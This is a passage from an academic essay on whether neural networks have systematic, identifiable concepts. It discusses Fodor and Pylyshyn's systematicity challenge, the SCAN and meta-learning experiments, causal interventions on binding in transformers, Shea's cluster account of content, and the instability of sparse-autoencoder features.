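Researchers could now run the experiment that Calvo Garzón described by training several networks to sort the same categories from samples that do not overlap, some broad and others narrow, and then comparing the networks' layouts on a common set of new items. If the distances between prototypes were closely similar despite the different training, the argument from collateral information would be much weaker. If the distances differed between networks that sorted equally well, as they did between Townsend's smaller face networks even with the same training photographs, Churchland would have to either deny that the networks share concepts or give up the claim that distance determines content.

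A harder test would combine this with matching without labels. Suppose a method used only the two layouts to pair the concepts of a system trained only on pictures with those of a system trained only on text, and its pairings agreed with a dictionary even for close neighbours such as SPANIEL and SETTER. Churchland could then claim to have a way to show that two minds share concepts without first assuming that they share any, which Fodor and Lepore thought impossible. The result would be more convincing if adding new dimensions and unusual items, such as animate rocks and cows in the sea, did not change the pairings.

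Systematic failures of the same test would support Fodor and Lepore's objection. The strongest evidence would be close matches, across a wide range of stimuli, between representations that respond to different things, or poor matches between systems that apply a word to the same things and reason with it in the same way. It would also support their objection if methods that don't use labels worked only for models trained on similar material, and failed whenever the two systems had learnt about the world through different senses.

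## Do trained networks compute with the parts of a complex representation?

Matching the concepts of two networks would not show that either network can combine them into thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about combination raises two easily confused questions: whether a trained network behaves systematically, and whether constituents inside the network cause that behaviour.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language whose only sentences are aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list in which no part of any entry stands for *a*. Such a mind would use the language perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than just three.

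Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can be systematic, so a network's success on new sentences does not refute them, though repeated failure would support their view that ordinary networks are poor models of human thought. Behaviour alone cannot settle two other claims, that activation patterns lack constituents and that constituents like Smolensky's cannot be causes, because both concern what happens inside a network.

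### How new is a new sentence?

Researchers test a network for systematicity by giving it sentences absent from its training data. Success is stronger evidence of systematicity the more these sentences differ from the training sentences. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguished three grades of systematicity.

| Grade | What the network can handle | Example |
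|---|---|---|
| Weak | New sentences in which every word has a position it also had in training | "Mary loves John", after other sentences with Mary as subject and John as object |
| Quasi | Embedded clauses too, if each word had the same position in some simple training sentence | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", after "Jane saw Tom" |
| Strong | Sentences with a word in a position it never had in training | "Mary loves John", when Mary has only ever been an object |

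Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic from early childhood. For example, a girl at the zoo hears her mother say "this is an otter" and soon says that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

He then asked which grade existing networks had reached. St. John and McClelland had trained a network to work out who did what to whom in sentences built from ten nouns and ten verbs, with each verb either active or passive. That allows 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and interpreted 97 per cent of the other 250 correctly. But each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so the training set could have lacked a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 in the test. That is extremely unlikely if the sentences were chosen at random, so the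 test could establish only weak systematicity. The same is true of the test of Chalmers's passive network.

Several connectionists tried to reach the strong grade. Phillips, in *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, combined tensors with a recurrent network, because tensors could represent structure but lacked an effective method of learning it. His network could not process embedded clauses, which Hadley had by then added to the requirements. Hadley also began to require that networks assign correct meanings, not just judge grammar. He and Hayward built a network to meet this standard in 1997, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted it was unclear whether they had avoided a classical architecture.

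That admission raises a difficulty for the whole approach, because the more structure designers build into a network, the more easily a classicist can call it an implementation of a classical system. A better test would be whether an ordinary network can learn the structure through training.

### Learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) ran such a test on the recurrent networks that were then the state of the art in machine translation. They invented a small language called SCAN, in which commands stand for sequences of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. The language has 13 words, which form 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of the networks, differing in size and design, five times each.

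| Test commands | What the networks learnt from | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | The other four-fifths | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | Commands that need up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations | "Turn left" alone, and other actions in all combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations | "Jump" alone, and other actions in all combinations | 1.2% |

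The random test requires only weak systematicity. The "jump" test is much closer to Hadley's otter example, and the networks failed it almost completely. They did better with "turn left" because they had seen its action, LTURN, combined with other actions in commands such as "walk left".

Even there, the mistakes were odd. One network processed "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second.

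Lake and Baroni also measured the cosine similarity between the networks' vectors for different commands. The vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. In Churchland's terms, the network had not placed JUMP among the other actions, and its ability to apply "twice" did not extend to JUMP's position. A classical rule that repeats whatever comes before "twice" would have worked wherever JUMP lay. A system that had found this rule should have needed only one or two combined commands with "jump" in its training set, but when Lake and Baroni added such commands, accuracy rose gradually, to 38 per cent with 8 commands and 88 per cent with 32.

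The test may be unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni accepted that this might be too opaque for a network. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Other architectures improved the scores without removing the basic problem. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

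### Practice at being systematic

At the end of the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many small tasks governed by similar rules, so that it would learn how to learn such rules. They did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Their task used nonsense words that stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. For example, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" repeats the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered 10 new questions.

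The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's large language models. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own rules and word meanings. Since "dax" might mean red in one episode and an operation in the next, the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to infer them from the examples in each episode. Lake and Baroni then froze its weights and gave it the task that the people had done.

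| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave every word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers, as one would sample answers from a group of people. When Lake and Baroni took only its most probable answers, the best of ten training runs got every answer right. According to their supplement, a typical run scored 92.9 per cent.

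The resemblance between the network's errors and people's is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included such mistakes in the training data, at about the rate people make them. A symbolic model that applies the correct rules but makes the same kinds of mistakes predicted people's answers to this task about as well as the network did. The network had a clear advantage only when people had to guess the meanings without examples, and for that comparison Lake and Baroni had trained it on other participants' guesses.

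The method also raised accuracy on SCAN's "jump" test to 99.78 per cent. For this test, training swapped the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" might mean "walk". The swaps supplied the information missing from the original test, that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run". This information plays much the same role as the classical assumption that John and the girl are both noun phrases, and the theorist adds both. The network got nothing right on SCAN's test of longer sequences, which Lake and Baroni regard as a failure of productivity rather than systematicity.

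Hadley's grades of systematicity are hard to apply here. Within a test episode, one colour word appears only by itself in the examples, and the network then has to combine it with the operations, which looks like strong systematicity. Across all of training, however, every word has almost certainly appeared in every position with many different meanings. Lake and Baroni say that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its questions do not resemble its examples.

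Critics have examined how close that resemblance has to be. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes combined the same operations as some training episode, ignoring which words and colours were involved. The network might therefore have memorised the combinations and learnt only to work out which word named which operation. They also found that its success rates on the three worst episodes were 41, 52 and 54 per cent. In the worst, it often treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only example containing that word applied it to a colour that had already been tripled, giving six circles. Other examples made the meaning of the word for "thrice" clear, so the six circles implied that the word for "twice" meant doubling.

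These are the worst cases out of 200, and a typical run was right about 95 per cent of the time overall. People had not attempted the same episodes, so they might also find an example that combines two operations confusing. The result is a problem for the claim that the network had grasped the rules, but it does not show that people would have done better.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report that the network does poorly on rules only slightly outside its training. The rules it was trained on produced at most eight circles, so they could have included "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". They also found that it behaved unsystematically on many problems within that range. Lake and Baroni tested 26 operations that had never appeared in training and reported over 99 per cent accuracy. The two results are compatible, because those operations were new arrangements of up to eight circles,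 of the same general kind as the ones in training. The network apparently handles new rules within the range it was trained on much better than rules outside it, whereas someone who understands "repeat five times" can follow "repeat nine times" without practice.

### Large language models

Large language models have trained on far more varied material. When Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 their colour task, it scored at best 58 per cent with the examples in order of length, and 14 per cent with them in random order. The human participants had also learnt in stages, with single operations before combinations, so the higher figure is the fairer comparison. Still, a system that had extracted the rules should not depend so heavily on the order of the examples.

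GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which even state-of-the-art language models failed to recombine familiar elements. It suggests that training models to predict one piece of an answer at a time may cause part of the problem, and investigates rewarding them for getting the whole answer right.

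*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies when models can carry out new sequences of familiar tasks, first with GPT-2-style models and then with the larger Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B. One condition it discusses is that each task, or combination of tasks, should appear at least sometimes in each position during training. A network that needs this is weakly systematic in Hadley's sense, because it can combine familiar parts in a new way only if each part has already appeared in the same position in training.

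This makes the behaviour of large models hard to interpret. They are trained on so much text that a common name has probably appeared in every grammatical position, so weak systematicity would be enough to handle nearly any ordinary sentence. Only a test using invented words, each introduced in a single position, would show whether a model has more than weak systematicity. Even if a model passed, we would still need to find out how it did so.

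### Exchanging one part for another

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), McCoy and colleagues looked for Smolensky's structure in recurrent networks that were not designed to have it. The networks were autoencoders, which compress a sequence into a single vector and reproduce the sequence from it. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate system to imitate these vectors using only tensor products. The fillers were items such as words, and the roles included places in the sequence.

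On artificial data, the imitations were very close, both for networks that read sequences from one end to the other and for networks that combined elements in a tree. So a network can develop something much like Smolensky's fillers and roles without a designer putting them there. This doesn't always happen, and the paper concludes that the usual tasks for training networks to represent sentences may not produce robust structure.

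A close imitation shows how a vector is arranged, but the network might not use that arrangement. To find out, researchers change the part of the activation that seems to encode a filler and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses that arrangement. In one version, called an interchange intervention, they replace that part with activation from the same network running on a different input.

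Suppose we give a network a program that sets *a* = 3, *b* = 7, *c* = *a* and *d* = *c*, and it correctly outputs 3 as the value of *d*. We then run the network on a second program that differs only in setting *a* = 5, record the activity of one component, and insert that activity into the same component while rerunning the first program. If the output changes to 5, the component carried the value of *a* that the network used to produce its output.

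Replacing the whole of the last layer would also change the answer to 5, but only because that layer already contains the answer. Exchanging a small part of the network at an earlier stage is more informative. The exchange should also work for other numbers and leave the value of *b* unchanged. Otherwise, it may have produced the predicted output by accident.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) applied this method to a transformer that had learnt to follow chains of variables like these. Between training steps 34,000 and 105,400, its accuracy rose from 56 to 99 per cent, and it ended up reliable whatever the length of the chain. For each program, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain that led to the answer. They then replaced the activity of components in the network with the activity of the same components on the altered program.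 A replacement counted as successful if the network gave the new number.

Binding is harder to test, because the experimenter has to change which things go together without changing the things themselves. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) examined how language models keep track of pairs such as a green square and a blue circle. They found that the models attach a "binding ID vector" to each item, which marks "green" and "square" as belonging together.

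A made-up example with two units shows how we could swap such tags. Let the contents be SQUARE (1, 1), GREEN (2, 2), CIRCLE (3, 3) and BLUE (4, 4). We add the tag (0.5, −0.5) to SQUARE and GREEN, the first pair, and (−0.5, 0.5) to CIRCLE and BLUE, the second pair.

| Item | With its original tag | After we exchange the shapes' tags |
|---|---|---|
| Green | (2.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Square | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
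| Blue | (3.5, 4.5) | (3.5, 4.5) |
| Circle | (2.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 2.5) |

A later layer can identify each item by adding its two numbers and read its tag by subtracting the second number from the first. Originally, the square and green both have a difference of 1, so the square is green. After the exchange, the square has a difference of −1, which matches blue. The sums are unchanged, so the network should still recognise a square but now report that it is blue.

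Feng and Steinhardt used causal interventions to show that real models use the tags this way. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from two families, Pythia and LLaMA. The tags form a continuous space, and the distance between two tags reflects how easily the model can distinguish them. Variable names in a computer program have no such distances, since *x* is either the same variable as *y* or another one.

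*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that they use three mechanisms to retrieve a bound item. Earlier researchers had thought that models used only the item's position, as one might look for the third pair in a list. This positional mechanism works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models supplement it with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through its partner, and a reflexive one, which points to the item directly.

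### Are these parts causes, and are they symbols?

Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a constituent we can only calculate from a vector never occurs in the network, and so cannot affect anything. The tag in the invented case is such a constituent, because the activity of each of the two units depends on both the tag and the content. Yet if we swap the tags and leave the contents alone, the answer changes from green to blue. The tag is therefore a cause, if a cause is something that would change the effect if we changed it and held everything else fixed.

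Fodor could reply that we really altered the activity of two units, and that only the units have causal effects. But the same argument applies to a computer, where altering a symbol means altering voltages. If he accepts that a symbol made up of voltages can be a cause, he needs a reason to deny that a tag can be one. He might say that a symbol has its own location, so we can alter it without disturbing its neighbours. But we can also alter the tag without disturbing the content, because the later layer responds to them separately.

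A better objection is that an intervention can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, in which case its response would be weak evidence of how it normally works. Taking the replacement activity from another real input reduces this risk, although a combination of activity from two inputs may still be unusual. The evidence is strongest when an exchange produces the right answer for many different items, because damage to the network would be unlikely to do that.

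These experiments support Smolensky less directly than they may seem to, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word it reads. The vectors for "green" and "square" actually occur, each in its own place, and to that extent transformers have the separate parts that Fodor asked for. The autoencoders, which compress a whole sequence into one vector, are closer to Smolensky's proposal. The corresponding experiment on them is to replace one filler and check whether the network reproduces the sequence with only that item changed.

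Whether a classicist can fairly call all this an implementation of symbols depends on the network. The label seems fair for the transformer that follows chains of variables, because a simple rule predicts its answers almost perfectly, however long the chain. The rule is "Look up the variable, and if its value is another variable, look that one up too", and it explains what the network does more simply than any description of its weights could.

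The charge of mere implementation is less fair to language models that rely on a mixture of mechanisms. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that if a network merely implements a classical system, its internal states are irrelevant to psychology. But to predict when one of these models will confuse two pairs of items, we have to know where the pairs occur in the text and perhaps how far apart their tags are. The symbolic description omits this information because it specifies only which items belong together. Smolensky's view that classical rules approximate what a network does fits these models better.

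The classicist can reply that such confusions are failures of memory and that the rule itself is still symbolic, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about sentences that overload us. But in the models that Feng and Steinhardt studied, the tags that bind the items together also make some pairs harder to distinguish than others, so there may be no separate program that is free of the limits of memory.

None of this meets Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that systematicity follow from the architecture. The transformer that follows variables had the same architecture when it scored 56 per cent as when it scored 99, and only its weights had changed. Goodale and Mascarenhas ask for something weaker and more reasonable than a law. Like Aizawa and Matthews, they accept that one can contrive an unsystematic symbolic system, but its grammar would need an extra distinction between terms. Without that distinction,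 a symbolic system is systematic by default.

A connectionist can say something similar about a network that has already learnt a single binding mechanism for every pair. But an untrained network has no such mechanism, so the connectionist also has to explain how people acquire one. Lake and Baroni's training method is one possible explanation, since it makes a standard network much more systematic without giving it separate symbols. They admit that children do not develop by practising on a long series of artificial grammars, but point out that children do get better at learning words and combining functions as they grow older. If that improvement depends on practice, children, like the network, should be better at the kinds of combination they have practised than at others.

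## Can a network's concepts be identified, and do they stay the same?

Researchers who swap one part of a network's activity for another must first decide which part to swap, so their experiments depend on some view of what carries a concept inside a network. In writing, what carries a concept is easy to pick out because words have spaces around them, but a layer of hidden units has no such gaps.

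The invented colour network has three hidden units, A, B and C. A red tile produces the vector (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), a purplish red tile (0.85, 0.2, 0.3) and a blue tile (0.6, 0, 0.8). At least four things could be the vehicle of RED.

| Candidate | In this network | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A unit | High activity in A | A is also fairly active for blue |
| A whole vector | (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) | The purplish red has a different vector |
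| A direction | A's activity minus C's, which is 0.7, 0.55 and −0.2 for the three tiles | Many other directions also separate the reds from the blue |
| A cluster | The region around the two reds | We have to decide where the region ends |

The choice matters to the dispute about holism because two networks can share a concept under one choice but not under another. For instance, the two reds share a cluster but not a vector.

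### Clusters as vehicles

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, attributed much of the problem to the habit of treating single units as the vehicles of content. On that view, a pattern's content combines the contents of all the units, so adding one unit to a layer changes what every pattern means. Networks of different sizes could then rarely share a content. Even an untrained network with random weights would have contents, since some set of inputs excites each of its units.

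Nicholas Shea proposed that the vehicles of content are clusters, an idea he developed in a 2007 paper, "Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems". To find the clusters, we train a network to sort samples, then present the samples again without changing the weights. We plot the hidden-layer vector for every sample that the network classifies correctly. Points that are close together and far from the rest form a cluster. Clusters appear only as the network learns, so on this account learning produces both the vehicles and their contents.

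Clusters play a role in the network's processing, as well as being a convenient way to draw the results. The next layer receives only the hidden layer's activity, and its weights are fixed after training, so two nearby points give it similar input. Shea compares a cluster to the range of voltages that a digital computer treats as a 1. He admits that the comparison is inexact, because differences within a cluster sometimes affect later processing.

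He thinks we should treat clusters as having content when four conditions hold:

1. The network correctly classifies new samples whose input patterns did not occur in training.
2. The new samples fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training samples.
3. They do so because they share some property with those training samples.
4. That property is relevant to the task.

If we described only the weights and activity levels, the network's success on new samples would look like luck. We can explain that success by saying that the hidden layer detects a property that the old and new samples share. A cluster therefore represents a sample as having a property, which must be common to the samples in that cluster, distinguish them from those in other clusters, and bear on what the network's outputs represent.

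A network's hidden layer can become sensitive to properties that are not among its inputs. In 1989, Geoffrey Hinton described a network that learnt to answer questions about family relationships, and its hidden layer came to track people's ages and nationalities. In another, often-repeated story, a network learnt to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks but failed on a new batch. The original photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, so the network had learnt to detect the difference in light. Its success on the first batch therefore gave no reason to think it represented tanks.

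This account allows for error. If a new sample is a consonant but falls into the cluster for vowels, the hidden layer misrepresents it as a vowel. The output will usually be wrong too, though a second mistake may happen to correct the first. Informational atomists struggle to explain why a fox mistaken for a dog at dusk doesn't become part of what DOG means. Shea can answer that the cluster's content depends on the samples the network classified correctly in training, which did not include the fox.

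But "correctly" assumes a standard set by the person who trained the network and decided what each output stands for. Shea accepts that the hidden layer's content comes from the outputs in this way. He suggests that natural selection might set the standard for animals. He also has to exclude gerrymandered properties such as "red or blue or green or yellow", which every red sample has. To do this, he assumes that some properties are natural, meaning that they figure in laws of nature, and leaves it to other philosophers to say which.

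Fodor and Lepore argued that a layer with an extra unit has an extra semantic dimension, and so different contents. Shea replies that the semantic dimensions are clusters, not units, and that layers of different sizes can sort samples into the same clusters. He also holds that a cluster's content does not include its relations to other clusters. He uses geometry to identify which points belong together, but holds that a property in the world determines what they represent.

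Townsend's small face networks differed in which people they represented as similar. On Churchland's theory, they therefore had different concepts of the people they named, but on Shea's they could have had the same ones. Shea treats a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure as strong evidence of shared content, but he does not treat a low score as evidence against it. He presents his theory as a way of working out Churchland's programme, but this part of it is closer to Fodor's view.

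Some holism remains because a cluster's property must be distinctive. Suppose a network has one cluster for dogs and another for fish. "Mammal" and "dog" both describe what is common to the first cluster and missing from the second. If the network then learns to recognise cats and forms a third cluster, "mammal" no longer distinguishes the dogs, so the content of the dog cluster may have changed although none of its points moved. This is much milder than the holism Fodor and Lepore feared, because only clusters in the same layer matter, and learning a new fact about Nebraska need not create a new cluster.

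A more serious limit of Shea's theory is that a cluster represents something like "this is a dog", a complete claim about whatever is in front of the network. Shea says that his theory does not extend to concepts as components of thoughts. So he weakens the case for holism about simple classification, but does not explain how the DOG in "dogs bark" could be the same concept as the DOG in "my dog is ill".

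### Many beliefs in one set of weights

Clusters also exist only while the network is processing something. You believe that dogs have fur even when you are asleep, so a connectionist has to find that belief in the weights. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that the weights may contain no such belief.

They began with an assumption of everyday psychology. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. Everyday psychology allows that she might go because of the e-mail alone, even though her desire to talk to her assistant, with the matching belief, would have been reason enough. This makes sense only if her beliefs are separate states, each of which can be active or idle on a given occasion.

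Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a small network, A, to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained another network, B, on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". The extra proposition had no connection or unit of its own in B. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and every weight that helped B to judge one proposition helped it to judge others. It seemed to make no sense to ask whether B's information about fish eggs played a part when B judged that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

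One could identify beliefs with patterns of activity instead, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already objected that beliefs last while activity comes and goes. Andy Clark replied that they had described the networks at the wrong level. Cluster analysis may reveal interpretable states even if the units and weights show no separate beliefs, just as a computer has symbols that a list of its voltages doesn't show. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel offered a counterexample intended to show that one representation can be causally active while others stored in the same connections are not. Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett would deny that everyday psychology involves any claim about separate inner states, since they think that having a belief is a matter of how one can be expected to behave.

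A toy network suggests why a fact can be separable without having its own weights. The network has four input units and one output unit, and a positive output means "true".

| Proposition | Input code | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Fish have fur | (1, −1, 1, −1) | −1 |
| Fish have eggs | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 |

To store a proposition, we multiply its code by the correct output, divide by four and add the result to the weights. After the two propositions about fur, the weights are (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Adding the proposition about eggs changes all four weights, to (0.25, 0.75, −0.25, 0.25), and the network gives the correct output for all three propositions. No single weight stores the fact about eggs, but we can delete it by subtracting (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without changing the answers about fur.

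This works because the three codes are at right angles. If "fish have eggs" had the code (1, 1, 1, −1), storing it would move the answer about dogs from 1 to 1.5 and the answer about fish fur from −1 to −0.5. The facts would then be only partly separable. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's networks also had hidden units, which make the effects of a change in the weights harder to separate. So their argument from shared weights does not establish that beliefs lack separate causal roles, but the toy network does not show that beliefs have such roles in a realistic case.

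Sharing weights does not by itself lead to meaning holism either. Every fact in the toy network depends on the same four weights, but what "dogs have fur" represents does not depend on whether the network has learnt about eggs. Fodor could accept that a brain stores many facts in the same connections and still hold that each concept has its content independently of the others.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

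Researchers face a similar problem in interpreting the activity of large language models, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable if only a few features are active at a time.

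Suppose a layer has two units and represents three properties by the directions BLUE (1, 0), SQUARE (−0.5, 0.87) and STRIPED (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Something that is only blue produces (1, 0), and a blue square produces the sum of BLUE and SQUARE, (0.5, 0.87). A striped blue square would produce (0, 0), which is also what the layer produces when none of the properties is present, so the network could not distinguish the two cases.

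A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover the directions from a large collection of activation vectors. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it with two equations. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *x* is an activation vector and *f* lists how strongly each feature is active. *E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and σ removes negative values. The first equation encodes the vector as features, and the second adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of *D*, to give the reconstruction *x̂*. In a common version, training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce this loss:

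loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (the sum of the strengths in *f*)

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder tends to use few features at a time. λ sets the weight of this second penalty.

Let the autoencoder use the three correct directions for both encoding and decoding, with constants of 0 and λ = 0.1.

| Input | Vector | Strengths (BLUE, SQUARE, STRIPED) | Reconstruction | Loss |
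|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something blue | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| A blue square | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

The autoencoder identifies the right features in both cases but, because of interference, gives the blue square only half the strength it should have. A better encoder might remove the error by giving BLUE and SQUARE their full strength of 1 each, leaving a loss of 0.2. But a single extra feature for BLUE SQUARE, pointing along (0.5, 0.87), could also remove the error and leave a loss of only 0.1.

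An autoencoder's training loss can favour a compound feature even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately. In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder may learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, because it needs only one active feature per object instead of two. Anyone who looked only at the larger autoencoder might conclude that the network had no concept of blue.

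*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds another limit. If two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder of any size trained only to reconstruct activity cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. Quine's linguist has the same difficulty, because he never sees a rabbit without also seeing undetached rabbit parts.

### The same feature in different contexts

A feature can be stable in four ways. It can respond to the same property in every context, reappear when researchers repeat the analysis on the same model, reappear when they train the model again, or have a counterpart in a different model.

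Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires stability across contexts, since a constituent has to make the same contribution wherever it occurs. Smolensky's COFFEE vectors lacked this stability because they varied with the container. Features in sparse autoencoders can lack it for a different reason, which researchers call feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L. If the autoencoder also has a feature for "lion", the general feature may not activate on that word, even though it starts with L.

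*A is for Absorption* (2024), the paper that named the effect, also measured a related one, in which one feature in a small autoencoder splits into several in a larger one. Its classifiers had to recognise a word's first letter from a limited number of features. For L, accuracy rose sharply when the classifier could use two features instead of one, so the autoencoder had divided L-words between them. For N, a second feature made little difference. Absorption was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those that allowed fewer features to be active at once.

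These are settings of the autoencoder, and changing them does not change the language model. Absorption happens because the autoencoder can lower the penalty in its loss by building the information about L into the LION feature and leaving the general feature off whenever "lion" occurs. At least some of the context-dependence therefore comes from the autoencoder, so the inactive feature is not evidence that the language model's own representation of L changes from word to word.

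Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million activation vectors. Those trained on fewer vectors often had less absorption than those trained on all 500 million.

### The same model analysed again

Paulo and Belrose tested whether training an autoencoder twice would produce the same features. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activity from the same language model, presented in the same order, and varied only the random starting weights.

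The features of two autoencoders come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them to maximize their total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

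Autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their roughly 131,000 features. Autoencoders trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their roughly 33,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Someone using only the second autoencoder would have seen no sign of the first feature.

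Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, extended this work to 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable. They required only the decoder directions to match, an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's double match, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

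Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructions and passed the results back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features worsened the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and in 11 per cent of those of stable ones.

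However, these features together occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not random. The two-unit layer shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder finds BLUE, SQUARE and STRIPED, while another finds the three opposite directions, (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). No feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so none match. Yet either set can produce every vector in the layer. For example, the first produces (1, 0) from BLUE alone, and the second by adding (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87).

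To check this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions. They confined 20 of the features to a single plane and let the other 80 point in any direction. Autoencoders recovered those 80 almost perfectly. The features they found in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs and matched the real ones poorly. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

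Analysts can also vary the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's double match to compare autoencoders trained on part of the data with one trained on all 500 million vectors. The figures below are for the model Gemma 2 2B and two types of autoencoder. The standard type uses the penalty on activity, while BatchTopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active.

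| Vectors used | BatchTopK features that matched the full-data run | Standard features that matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

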